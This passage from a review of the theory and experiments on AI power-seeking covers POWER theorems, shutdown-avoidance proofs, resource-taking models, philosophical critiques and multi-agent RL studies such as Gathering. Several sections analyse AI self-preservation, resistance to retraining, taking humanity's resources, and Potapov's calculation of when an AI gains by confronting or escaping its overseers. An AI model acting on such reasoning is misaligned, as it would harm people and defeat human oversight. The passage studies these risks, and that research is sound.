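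The theorems also assume a finite world that the agent can observe completely, and a policy that is exactly optimal. Turner and colleagues note that real tasks rarely take place in such a world and that trained agents rarely have such a policy. In 2023, Turner added a much more critical note to his informal account of the work, calling it correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. An agent trained with a reward function does not necessarily adopt that function as its goal.

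### From optimal agents to trained ones

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) closes part of that gap without assuming optimal behaviour. It shows that similar tendencies appear in many other ways of making decisions, including some that involve learning. These methods are all "retargetable", meaning that changing the agent's goal or other settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. More of these settings lead the agent to a larger set of outcomes than to a smaller one, because the larger set contains more outcomes to aim at.

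Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, used this result to study what happens after training. They assume that training gives an agent some goal that fits its behaviour so far, though perhaps not the one its designers intended. For example, researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level, so its behaviour fitted both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

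Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour in training. They then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Training never reached any of the states that can follow, so it doesn't constrain their rewards. Rearranging those rewards gives another goal that fits the training equally well, and the counting argument applies again.

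In their model, the agent gets the shutdown reward once but can return to some other states repeatedly. Let *n* be the number of these states whose discounted visits add up to more than one. Then at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is 75% with three such states and 99% with 99. A state the agent can stay in, but that takes two steps longer to reach than shutdown, counts towards *n* only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.62.

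Some of the assumptions Krakovna and Kramar state are strong. They assume that training picks a goal at random from the set compatible with training, whereas real training may favour some goals over others. They also assume that no reward is negative, but an agent that expected only bad outcomes from carrying on might prefer to shut down. The theorem also requires the new situation to be completely cut off from the training states, so it does not cover an agent that has already learned during training what shutdown is worth. Their result is therefore a warning about unfamiliar situations and a reason to include shutdown in training, but not an estimate of how often real systems will resist shutdown.

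### Taking resources from a region nobody defends

The POWER theorems deal with states and the routes between them, not with resources as such. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modelled resources directly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divided a model universe into regions. An agent can use resources from one region to act in another, and it values the final state of each region separately. They asked what the agent would do with a region it did not care about.

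The answer depends on what they call a "cheap lunch", a plan that may need resources at first but returns them all and adds more. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. If such a plan exists in a region the agent does not care about, and the extra resources would let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal strategy takes resources from that region.

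They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn any bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. Suppose it wants as many 1s as possible in region A, which starts as 0000, and does not care about region B, which also has four bits. Using only region A, it has to burn two bits to flip the other two, leaving two 1s. If it burns all four bits in B instead, it can turn A into 1111.

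A little concern for B is not enough to protect it. In this example, the extra resources are worth two points, so the agent will still take something from B if it values B's best state less than two points more than its worst. Greater concern might not help either. If the agent wants 1s in B too, it will burn or flip nearly every 0 there, and anyone who liked the original pattern will lose it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply this to people by imagining that we live in region B. They argue that a powerful agent would trade with us only while trading brought it more than taking what we have. They also argue that plentiful resources in space would not lead such an agent to leave us alone, because it would still gain by taking Earth's as well, unless doing so used up more than it brought in.

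The model is weakest at representing other agents. It treats the people in region B as part of the environment. They might make resources harder to take, but they do not plan, form alliances or respond to what they expect the agent to do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model handles other agents only if the main agent can already predict the results of its actions. If people could make every attempt to take their resources a net loss, the agent would have no incentive to try, just as a sunbird has no incentive to defend flowers when doing so takes too much energy.

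Benson-Tilsen and Soares also assume that the agent always finds the best strategy, though they accept that no practical system could calculate it in a realistic environment. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, once speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the whole Earth into computers. Their model gives some indication of what such a machine would do if it could find the best strategy, but not of whether a system with limited abilities would find it.

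### Which kinds of control the proofs cover

| Behaviour | What the proofs establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions when shutdown rules out many other lasting outcomes | Whether training gives real systems such goals |
| Keeping options open | Often optimal for most reward functions when one choice leads to more outcomes than another | How often real choices have the required structure |
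| Resource control | Optimal when resources repay the cost of getting them and allow a better result | Whether limited agents would find such plans |
| Exclusion | Nothing directly | Whether the agent would keep rivals away from what it gathers |
| Domination | Nothing | Whether making others obey would be useful |

Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents with optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking POWER takes power away from others. Even for the behaviours their proofs do cover, showing that power would help an agent does not show that the agent will pursue it, as Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

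The gap matters because an agent can keep its options open without harming anyone. A robot that charges its battery and avoids falling down the stairs is preserving itself in the theorems' sense. Whether it would also unplug another robot to use the socket depends on how many sockets there are, how the other robot would respond and whether the two will meet again, none of which appear in a model with only one agent.

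## The view that it depends on which goals the agent has

On the fourth view, whether an agent seeks control depends on the details of its goals. A robot with a low battery may have a reason to unplug another robot, but not if it also wants the other robot to finish its work. Knowing only that an agent has no social drives, or only that it has a goal, is not enough to predict what it will do. The main defenders of this view are philosophers who have examined the case for instrumental convergence and think it supports much weaker conclusions than its proponents draw.

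### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help agents with many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents are likely to pursue power. The argument for an AI catastrophe depends on the strongest, that many agents are likely to pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

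Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) gives a simpler reason why agents often don't pursue useful things, which is that getting them takes time and may not work. An AI that wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would gain nothing by first developing new technology, because that would delay the milk.

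The scale of control-seeking also matters. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank for money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks so few people try to rule the world partly because most find the idea unappealing, not just because they expect to fail.

Sharadin (2024) examines two accounts of what it means for something to "promote" a goal, and argues that both undermine the alarming conclusions people draw from instrumental convergence.

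The usual reply to Thorstad is that training may give an AI the wrong goals, so it may lack the scruples that stop him from robbing banks. Thorstad agrees that some misalignment is likely but thinks most of it would be mild. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. To threaten humanity, an AI would have to have far too little concern about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that it outweighed that concern.

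Suppose an AI counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000 points and each paperclip as a gain of 1. It would disempower us if that let it make 1,001 extra paperclips, but not if paperclips could never earn it more than 500 points in total. So even an agent that cares a great deal about people can be dangerous if nothing limits how much it values something else.

Thorstad doubts that advanced systems would have goals this crude. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This answer shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but it is weak evidence of how a model would act during a long task with real tools. LeCun and Pinker insist that intelligence and motivation are separate. If they are right, an AI could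 explain why something is wrong and still do it.

### Dreamland

Thorstad also makes three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues, which show that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions in certain environments. The first is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. If an AI were already trying to take over, the theorems would help explain why it might resist being switched off, but they don't show that it would try to take over.

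An agent that needs resources to keep its options open might not take ours. Gallow points out that disempowering people might remove options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is also compatible with kind goals. For example, an agent that wants to save the whales has more power when it is better placed to save them.

This objection counts against the claim that the theorems predict a catastrophe. It is less reassuring about whether AI will seek control at all, because resisting shutdown is already a form of control-seeking.

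Thorstad's next objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. In the earlier example, shutdown was one of four lasting outcomes and staying on led to the other three, so with random rewards, shutdown was best only one time in four. Thorstad replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network, and in each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep.

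Suppose Dreamland has nine states and there are still three lasting outcomes outside it. As before, the agent is so patient that only the outcome it ends up in matters. Each of the 12 outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, so entering Dreamland is best 75% of the time. With 97 dream states, it is best 97% of the time. Most agents would therefore enter Dreamland, by the same counting argument that showed most would avoid shutdown.

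Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems face a dilemma. If they accept this result, we could easily remove the danger by giving AI systems a Dreamland. If they reply that a clever agent would see the dream states as much the same, they are making assumptions about what the agent values instead of counting states. In the example, an agent that valued all nine dream states equally would in effect be choosing among four outcomes again, and Dreamland would be best only one time in four.

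A defender can reasonably take the second option. Most goals we might expect an AI to have are about things outside it, such as code that works or factories that run. Under these goals, many states of the world are better or worse than others, but counting 41 sheep is no better or worse than counting 40. This reply still relies on a claim about which goals AI systems will have, as any such argument must according to the fourth view.

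Dreamland would also be hard to build. The model's rules guarantee that an agent that enters it stays there forever, but a real computer that counts sheep needs electricity, and someone could unplug it. If the agent cared about its dreams, it would have a reason to protect the power supply, so it might still seek control.

### Goals an agent could have had

Thorstad's remaining objection is that we learn little about any actual agent by counting rearranged goals. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, the best outcome in one room at 2 and the best outcome in another room at 1. It will shut down because it acts on the values it has, even though most ways of rearranging them would make it do something else.

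The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad gives the analogy of meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four actions, and 18 of them make some crime the best choice. But this doesn't mean Thorstad was lucky not to become a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list would not make him more likely to commit one.

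The comparison assumes that training an AI works roughly as well as raising a person. Thorstad thinks the training need not work perfectly, because a superintelligent AI could learn from imperfect data that it would be better to shut down than to disempower humanity. He also points out that many well-known examples of training going wrong involve very simple systems. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. He doubts that a model trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge would make a similar mistake.

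*Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement from If Anyone Builds It, argues that current methods can give AI systems a huge variety of final goals, which researchers struggle to predict or shape. It compares AI systems with different goals to drivers with different destinations, nearly all of whom need to stop for fuel at some point.

Both sides can agree that training does not pick goals at random. This makes the theorems weaker as predictions. It also weakens the sceptics' reassurance, because training could favour shutdown-avoiding goals more strongly than a random draw would. For example, a company that rewards an agent for finishing long tasks despite interruptions may be rewarding persistence that is hard to tell apart from resistance to being stopped. We also cannot learn an agent's goals from its reward function, since the agent may not have adopted that function as its goal.

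### What random desires favour

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are drawn at random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and asks whether we could predict her choices without knowing what she wants. He assumes that our expectation of how much she likes a world is the same for every possible world, that she is as likely to like a world more than we expect as less, and that we can't infer anything about how much she likes one world from how much she likes others.

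If Sia makes a single choice between two actions, she is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever the actions are. For example, she is no more likely to prefer taking over a power station than leaving it alone. A single choice leaves out the main reason for gathering resources, which is to be better placed for later choices. Gallow also considers choices among several actions and choices made in sequence, and finds three biases.

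The first is towards actions that leave less to chance. When an action has many possible results, Sia will like some and dislike others, and these tend to average out. An action with a predictable result is more often either very good or very bad for her, and so is more often her best option. In Gallow's illustration with three actions, Sia chooses the most predictable 38% of the time and the others 33% and 29%. It isn't clear that this favours seeking power. Making herself smarter might leave more to chance, since she can't foresee what she would then do.

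Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and choose later between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make her choose *a*. The three possible outcomes are *a* with her old desires, *b* with her old desires, and *a* with her new ones. If the values of these outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each is best a third of the time, so she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time.

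The remaining bias is towards having more choices later. Suppose Sia sees a different prize each day for ten days and can take one, which ends the game. If her desires concern only which prize she gets, the first is her favourite 10% of the time, so she waits the other 90%. This strong bias comes from the same arithmetic that made shutdown unattractive in Turner and colleagues' model.

Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. She has 11 plans, since she can stop before any round or play them all. Only one starts with the safe option, so if she is equally likely to choose any plan, she has a 10-in-11 chance of pulling the trigger at least once.

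This result seems absurd because most agents we can think of need to be alive to get what they want. Sia may not, because her random desires can be about anything, including how she dies. Tarsney instead reasons that survival only adds options, because an agent that stays alive can still do nothing, which would have roughly the same effect on the world as being dead. His assumption seems more realistic than Gallow's for an AI that companies have trained to get things done in the world, but it is also an assumption about what the agent cares about.

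*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow without using random desires. It argues from premises about the agent's persistence that people's ability to override an AI is a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal. It acknowledges that Gallow finds no bias towards self-preservation. The argument applies only where its premises hold, and they may not hold for an agent that can get what it wants without persisting.

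### Why a weak bias might still matter

Gallow concludes that these biases support Bostrom's fear of a catastrophe only weakly, if at all. He stresses that a bias can make an action more likely without making it likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still unlikely to choose 500,000,000.

However, a takeover can be worrying even if it is no more likely than any other action, because the harm could be so great. Tarsney remarks that even a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Gallow proves that the probability that Sia chooses any given one of *n* possible actions is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. If she has four actions and one is a takeover, the probability of a takeover is at least 12.5%. This minimum falls to about 0.2% with ten actions, and it is negligible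 with thousands.

Small probabilities also add up across many agents. If each of 100 agents had an independent 1% chance of trying to seize control, the chance that at least one would try would be about 63%. This calculation overstates the risk when many of the agents are copies of one model, because copies probably share the same goals. A million copies might be closer to one independent chance than to a million. But if one copy had a dangerous goal, all the others could have it too.

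### When power predicts behaviour

Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for different outcomes. If one choice makes available everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to take it. Some resources, such as money and computing power, may help with every goal an agent could have. If they do, in his model an agent with any real preferences will almost certainly choose more of them when it gives up nothing to get them.

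Most real choices, however, involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that we can't always tell which option gives more power in a sense that predicts what agents will do. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent has two options. One option, the shield, lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other, the boost, lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to ½, leaving the rest at ⅙ each.

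| Agent | Expected value of the shield | Expected value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | ⅚ |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | ⅓ | ½ |

The easy-to-please agent chooses the shield because it only needs to avoid one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent chooses the boost because it wants one particular outcome. Neither option is more powerful in a way that would let us predict what an agent would choose if we knew nothing about it.

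This problem is smaller when an agent could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome it likes with certainty. Nothing could be better for an agent that maximises expected value, whether its goals are easy or hard to satisfy, and nearly absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict more about agents with a good chance of getting that much power, and relatively little about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't get close to it.

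An agent's goals affect how much risk it will take to gain power. Suppose absolute power would be worth 1 to an agent and a failed attempt would be worth 0. An agent that already expects 0.9 without trying will make the attempt only if its chance of success is above 90%, while one that expects 0.2 will try if its chance is above 20%. The second agent may therefore be a threat much earlier than the first.

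The example also shows why capability matters. Some people have suggested to Gallow that seeking power would be less costly for a superintelligence and therefore more likely. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so the suggestion assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. He is right about costs, but a more capable agent is also more likely to succeed at whatever it tries. As its abilities grow, an attempt to gain power may become worthwhile without any change in its goals. Tests on weaker systems could therefore miss the problem.

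An agent could also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power, just as Thorstad has of robbery. Tarsney thinks that if we knew nothing about an agent, we should consider this dislike no more likely than an intrinsic attraction to power. But designers are not in that position, since they can try to train an agent to have the dislike.

### Whether an agent has to keep its goals

Omohundro and Bostrom both expected AI systems to protect their goals, and Gallow's calculations partly support them. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require agents to protect their goals. They define instrumental rationality as taking suitable means to the goals one has. An agent that drops a goal will not achieve it, but by the time it fails, it no longer has that goal. They argue that the agent therefore never neglects the means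 to a goal it has.

A critic in the online discussion of the paper replied by adapting one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic argued that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and can see that she must keep the goal to get one.

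The critic seems right about Marian if she wants the wall to be blue whatever she wants tomorrow. But not every agent has to want things this way. For example, an AI might make 10 paperclips a day for two days, or it might change its goal after the first day and bake 10 cakes on the second. If the AI judges both days by its present goal, keeping that goal is worth 20 and changing it is worth 10. If it instead judges each day by the goal it has that day, both plans are worth 20, and it has no reason to resist the change. Another commenter pointed out a different problem with such an AI, which is that it would do best to give itself a very easy goal.

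Southan and colleagues do not predict that AI systems will abandon their goals, and they accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. In the discussion, Southan also found it plausible that developers will build AI systems that protect their goals, partly because people protect theirs. The paper's narrow result suggests that we can't infer resistance to retraining from rationality alone, and also need to know whether the agent judges the future by its present goals.

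### Leaving instead of fighting

Even an agent that wants to escape human control may not have to fight people to do so. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that people who expect conflict usually assume that AI would have to control Earth. Machines don't need air or mild weather, and space has far more energy and material than Earth. An advanced AI might therefore cooperate with people while it built industry somewhere like Mars, and gradually stop depending on us.

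Potapov starts from a model by Saklakov in which people may switch an AI off at any step, and the AI can confront them to remove that risk, at a one-time loss. Suppose the AI earns 1 point per step while running, has a discount factor of 0.99 and faces a 1% chance of shutdown after each step. Complying is worth about 50 points and running without risk is worth 100, so confrontation is worthwhile if the AI loses less than about 50 points by it. Now suppose the AI could be safely independent after 20 steps if it cooperated until then. Cooperating is then worth about 84 points, so confrontation is worthwhile only if the AI loses less than about 16. Potapov adds that the AI would probably lose more in an early conflict, because it would still need Earth's factories.

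Some animals make a similar choice. Pea crabs looking for a sea squirt mostly prefer an empty one to an occupied one, and young bush Karoo rats tend to move away without being driven out. But leaving works only when there is somewhere to go. A young red squirrel that finds no vacant territory has to take one over to survive. Mars is a poor option for an AI, since Potapov expects the move to take decades or even a century. In the example, if independence took 200 steps instead of 20, confrontation would be worthwhile at any cost below about 49, which is almost the same threshold as if leaving were impossible.

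The argument also depends on people letting the AI leave, and they may not trust it enough to do so. Even if it leaves, it might become much more dangerous to us once it has its own industry, whereas a crab that settles elsewhere is no more dangerous to the crab it avoided. Potapov answers that leaving would by then have removed many of the AI's reasons for conflict, "by making them irrelevant, not by making the system benevolent". Benson-Tilsen and Soares would disagree, because in their model an agent with plenty of resources elsewhere still takes ours if doing so brings a net gain.

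An AI that moved to Mars so that nobody could switch it off would still be seeking control over its own operation, even if it never harmed anyone or gave anyone orders. Potapov's argument shows that the same motive can lead an AI to confront others or to leave, depending on its other options.

### What removing social drives would change

If the fourth view is right, making an AI non-social is not enough to prevent control-seeking. An agent whose only goal is to calculate more digits of π has no interest in rank, but more computers would always help it, including ones that people need. Removing sociality is also unnecessary, because an AI could care about its relationships with people and have goals that give it no reason to control them, or enough concern for them to outweigh any such reason.

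Removing every social motive from an AI might even make it more likely to seek control. Thorstad's reasons for not robbing a bank are nearly all about other people, and an agent that cared about no one would not have those reasons. Social motives include both a status drive, which favours domination, and concern for other people's welfare, which counts against it. A designer therefore needs to know which of these motives an AI has and how strong they are compared with its other goals.

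Other agents' goals matter too. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and would all go along with anyone who suggested something else. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Power becomes at least partly a rival resource when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Two machines with no social drives could easily be in that position, for example if one had to fill a warehouse and the other had to keep it empty.

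## Agents without social motives that share a world

The two warehouse machines cannot both succeed, although neither has a motive to seek rank. Artificial agents like these lack the competitive ancestors that even solitary animals have. Some researchers have calculated how much an agent's position is worth when other agents share its world. Other researchers have trained agents on reward alone, put them together and recorded how the agents behaved.

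### When one agent's gain is another's loss

Game theorists call a game constant-sum if the players' rewards add up to the same total however it turns out. In chess, for example, the players always share one point. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, worked with Turner to extend POWER, the measure of how well an agent could do on average over many possible goals, to games with several players. A player's POWER is the most it could expect to get if everyone else kept to their current strategies:

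POWERᵢ(σ) = E[maxₐ rᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ)]

- σ is the set of strategies the players currently follow, and σ₋ᵢ is the same set without player i's.
- a is an action that player i could choose, and rᵢ is the reward it would expect from that action.
- E means the average over the goals that player i might have.

If the players' rewards always add up to c, their POWERs add up to at least c. They add up to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. A player's POWER equals its expected reward plus whatever it could gain by changing only its own strategy. The expected rewards add up to c, so the total POWER exceeds c by the sum of these possible gains, which is zero at an equilibrium.

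Suppose one robot hides a battery in one of two rooms and another searches one of them. Whichever robot ends up with the battery gets 10 points. Each robot has only one goal, so there are no other goals to average over.

| Hider picks the left room | Searcher picks the left room | Hider's POWER | Searcher's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 80% of the time | 60% of the time | 6 | 8 | 14 |
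| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | 5 | 5 | 10 |

In the first row, the hider always loses, but it could always win by switching rooms, so both robots have a POWER of 10. In the second row, the searcher could get 8 by always searching on the left, and the hider could get 6 by always hiding on the right. In the last row, neither robot could score more by changing its strategy. Their total POWER has fallen to the 10 points at stake, so one robot could have more only if the other had less.

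Stavrianos calls this power-scarcity and suggests that agents with opposed goals will compete harder for power as they become more capable. The theorem doesn't imply that every improvement makes power scarcer. For example, if the hider in the first row switched permanently to the right-hand room, it would win every time, but the total would stay at 20 because the searcher could switch too.

One commenter thought the result was obvious, since a player who gets better at a constant-sum game leaves less for the others to win. Turner replied that he had first expected the players' POWERs always to add up to the constant, and was surprised to be wrong. He also valued that the proof used the same idea of power as his single-agent theorems. He has since added the same warning about reward and goals to both Stavrianos's article and his own.

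The theorem assumes total conflict, which is its main limitation for explaining where control-seeking comes from. In a constant-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. The result therefore describes agents whose goals are already opposed, but most agents' goals are neither completely opposed nor identical.

### Agents with unrelated goals

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo studied the cases in between by simulating agents in small grid worlds. *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (Harris and Suo, 2022) describes their method and the last of these experiments. In an earlier experiment, they put two agents, a "human" and an "AI", on a three-by-three grid. Each agent could be in any of the nine cells, so there were 81 joint states. At every step, each agent moved or stayed in place and got a reward that depended on both agents' positions.

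The human learned first, finding the best policy for each of many randomly drawn reward functions while the AI moved at random. Harris and Suo then froze those policies and trained the AI to do as well as it could against each one. They meant this to represent an AI that learns so fast that people seem to stand still. Finally, they calculated each agent's POWER in each of the 81 states and the correlation between the two sets of figures. A correlation of 1 means that the states that are better for one agent are better for the other in exact proportion, and a negative correlation means that states that are better for one tend to be worse for the other.

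When the agents always had the same goal, the correlation was 1. The human had slightly more POWER when the AI was in the centre and the human was in a corner (0.921) than when they swapped places (0.914), because the AI was better at getting what both of them wanted. When their goals were unrelated, the correlation was about −0.5, and the human had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner. The AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was, apparently because the AI could exploit the human's fixed behaviour.

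Harris and Suo also gave the agents the same goal some of the time and unrelated goals the rest of the time. They had to raise the correlation between the goals to about 0.2 before the correlation between the agents' POWERs rose to zero. That threshold depends on how they mixed the goals, so it is not an estimate of how closely an AI would have to share our goals. But it does show that in this world, more POWER for the AI tended to mean less for the human, even when the AI had nothing against the human.

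The agents could not fight, steal from each other or block each other, since they could pass through one another and share a cell. They came into conflict because each agent's reward depended on both positions, so every move by the AI changed what each cell was worth to the human. Harris and Suo assumed this dependence. An AI with many options could steer towards joint states that suited it, and these suited the human only by chance. If each agent had cared only about its own cell, neither could have affected the other. The result therefore applies to agents whose goals concern things that others can change. Most useful goals, such as keeping a warehouse full, are probably of this kind.

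### What foresight and physical contact change

How far ahead an agent looks affects which positions it values. In a single-agent maze, Harris found that an agent with a discount factor of 0.01, which considers little beyond its next step, had about equal POWER at every junction. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the centre. Harris took this as a hint that several far-sighted agents might compete for the same few places, but noted that an experiment with one agent could not show whether they would.

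The later experiments with two agents only partly support the idea. Harris and Suo used a 31-cell maze and gave the agents unrelated goals. They first let the agents pass through each other, as before, and then forbade them from occupying the same cell, so one could block the other's path. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWERs.

| | Agents can pass through each other | Agents can block each other |
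|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (discount factor 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (discount factor 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Without contact, the far-sighted agents' interests were less opposed than the short-sighted agents' were. Contact made the short-sighted agents' interests less opposed, because both agents lost options when they were next to each other and so were better off apart. The far-sighted agents' interests became more opposed, because the AI could now trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The AI had the most POWER when the human was in that corridor and the AI was near enough to block the way out. Blocking it would have meant standing at the entrance and giving up many of its own options, so the AI could benefit from being able to trap the human even when doing so was not worthwhile. Harris and Suo noticed that this ability became valuable quite suddenly once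 the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

These experiments measured the value of positions, averaged over random goals. They did not show an AI with a particular goal going to the corridor and trapping the human. The human also never learned from what the AI did, whereas people who kept getting trapped would presumably start avoiding the corridor. Harris and Suo say their conclusions are based on anecdotal examples, not a systematic study.

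### Two apple collectors with a beam

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes an influential early experiment on whether trained agents attack each other over resources. In its game, Gathering, two agents moved around a grid and got a reward of 1 for each apple they collected. Each collected apple grew back after a fixed delay. Either agent could fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. A hit carried no reward or penalty for either agent, so the only reason to fire was to have more apples to oneself.

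The two agents learned separately over 40 million steps, in games of 1,000 steps each. Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long an agent stayed out after being hit, and counted how often the agents fired while both were in play. The agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or time-outs were long, and less so when apples were plentiful or time-outs were short.

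An agent can get more apples by attacking a rival if apples are scarce and the attack stops the rival from picking for long enough. Suppose two agents share a patch that grows one apple every five steps, so each gets 0.1 apples per step. One spends 10 steps attacking the other instead of picking, which loses it one apple. If the other agent then can't pick for 25 steps, the attacker gets 2.5 extra apples, more than it lost. If the other agent is stopped for only 5 steps, the attacker gets half an extra apple and would have done better to keep picking. If apples grow faster than both agents together can pick them, the attacker gets no extra apples.

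The discount factor matters too, since the attacker loses apples now and gains them later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the attack with the longer time-out has a discounted loss of about 0.96 and a discounted gain of about 2.0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is about 0.65 and the gain only about 0.32, so an impatient agent should leave its rival alone. Leibo and colleagues likewise found that trained agents attacked more if they gave more weight to the future, except when apples were so abundant that even these agents did not learn to attack. Territorial animals similarly stop defending food when its abundance passes an upper threshold.

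Agents with larger neural networks were also more aggressive, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. This supports the suspicion that tests on weak systems can miss control-seeking that stronger ones would show. But agents with a larger store of past experience to learn from were less aggressive, because practice improved their dodging of the beam more than their aim.

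Leibo and colleagues then matched aggressive and peaceful agents against each other. In most of the settings where individual and shared interests conflicted, the result was a prisoner's dilemma: each agent does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. Two aggressive agents tended to take turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got any. Agents therefore had a defensive reason to attack even if they felt no fear.

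The same kind of learner could also become cooperative. In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents (the wolves) chased a third (the prey). When one wolf caught the prey, every wolf near it got a reward. The wolves hunted together more often when a joint capture earned a larger reward. Larger networks made them *more* cooperative in this game, because coordinating a hunt was harder to learn than hunting alone. Greater ability seems to have helped the agents learn whichever difficult behaviour the game rewarded.

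In one respect, these results fit LeCun's claim that instrumental goals are weak, because agents did not learn to attack when attacking brought them nothing. But Leibo and colleagues trained different agents for each level of scarcity. Giving plenty of apples to agents that had already become aggressive would have been a better test of whether aggression stops once it is useless. The differences in how often agents fired appeared early in training and mostly lasted.

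Researchers still use Gathering. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes a version with about 120 places where apples grow. In this version, agents can share peacefully, and attacks waste time and reduce the total collected.

### Twelve agents and an orchard they can destroy

In Gathering, apples always grow back. In the orchard Perolat and colleagues designed, an empty spot has a 10% chance per step of producing an apple if more than four others are nearby, a 1% chance if one or two are, and no chance if none are. When all twelve agents had beams, not just the one that took over a territory, their behaviour passed through three phases.

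For roughly the first 900 games, the agents moved about at random and gradually got better at finding apples. They gained nothing from using the beam and soon learned not to. Then they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the orchard halfway through each game, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. After about 1,500 games they learned that, when apples were very scarce, removing a rival with the beam left more for themselves. They gradually fired more often, and even when apples were more plentiful, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

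The fighting saved the orchard because it kept some of the agents out of the game at any time, and the rest could not pick apples fast enough to destroy it. When the researchers ran the same game without the beams that agents used to exclude each other, the fighting ended, but the agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the game. *Gossip Agents* (2026), which describes this earlier work, attributes the recovery to the exclusion of competitors and not to voluntary restraint.

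The agents were willing to fire even when apples were abundant, whereas sunbirds give up their territories when nectar is plentiful. The difference may be that twelve agents harvesting freely could soon empty a full orchard, so an agent could gain by removing rivals before any shortage began.

After 3,000 games, an agent that fired its beam collected more than one that did not, no matter how many others fired theirs. The only stable outcome was for all twelve agents to fire, although the average harvest was highest when only five did.

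Perolat and colleagues also tested whether exclusion depends on how easy it is, using maps in which walls divided the apples into regions. When each region had a single entrance, some agents kept the others out and collected many more apples. When the regions had extra entrances or no walls, the agents' harvests were more equal. Biologists would expect this from economic defendability, since a space with one entrance takes less effort to guard. The first agent to learn to keep rivals out stayed ahead for the rest of training when some regions were richer than others, but eventually lost its lead when the regions were equally rich.

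### Hiding the tools

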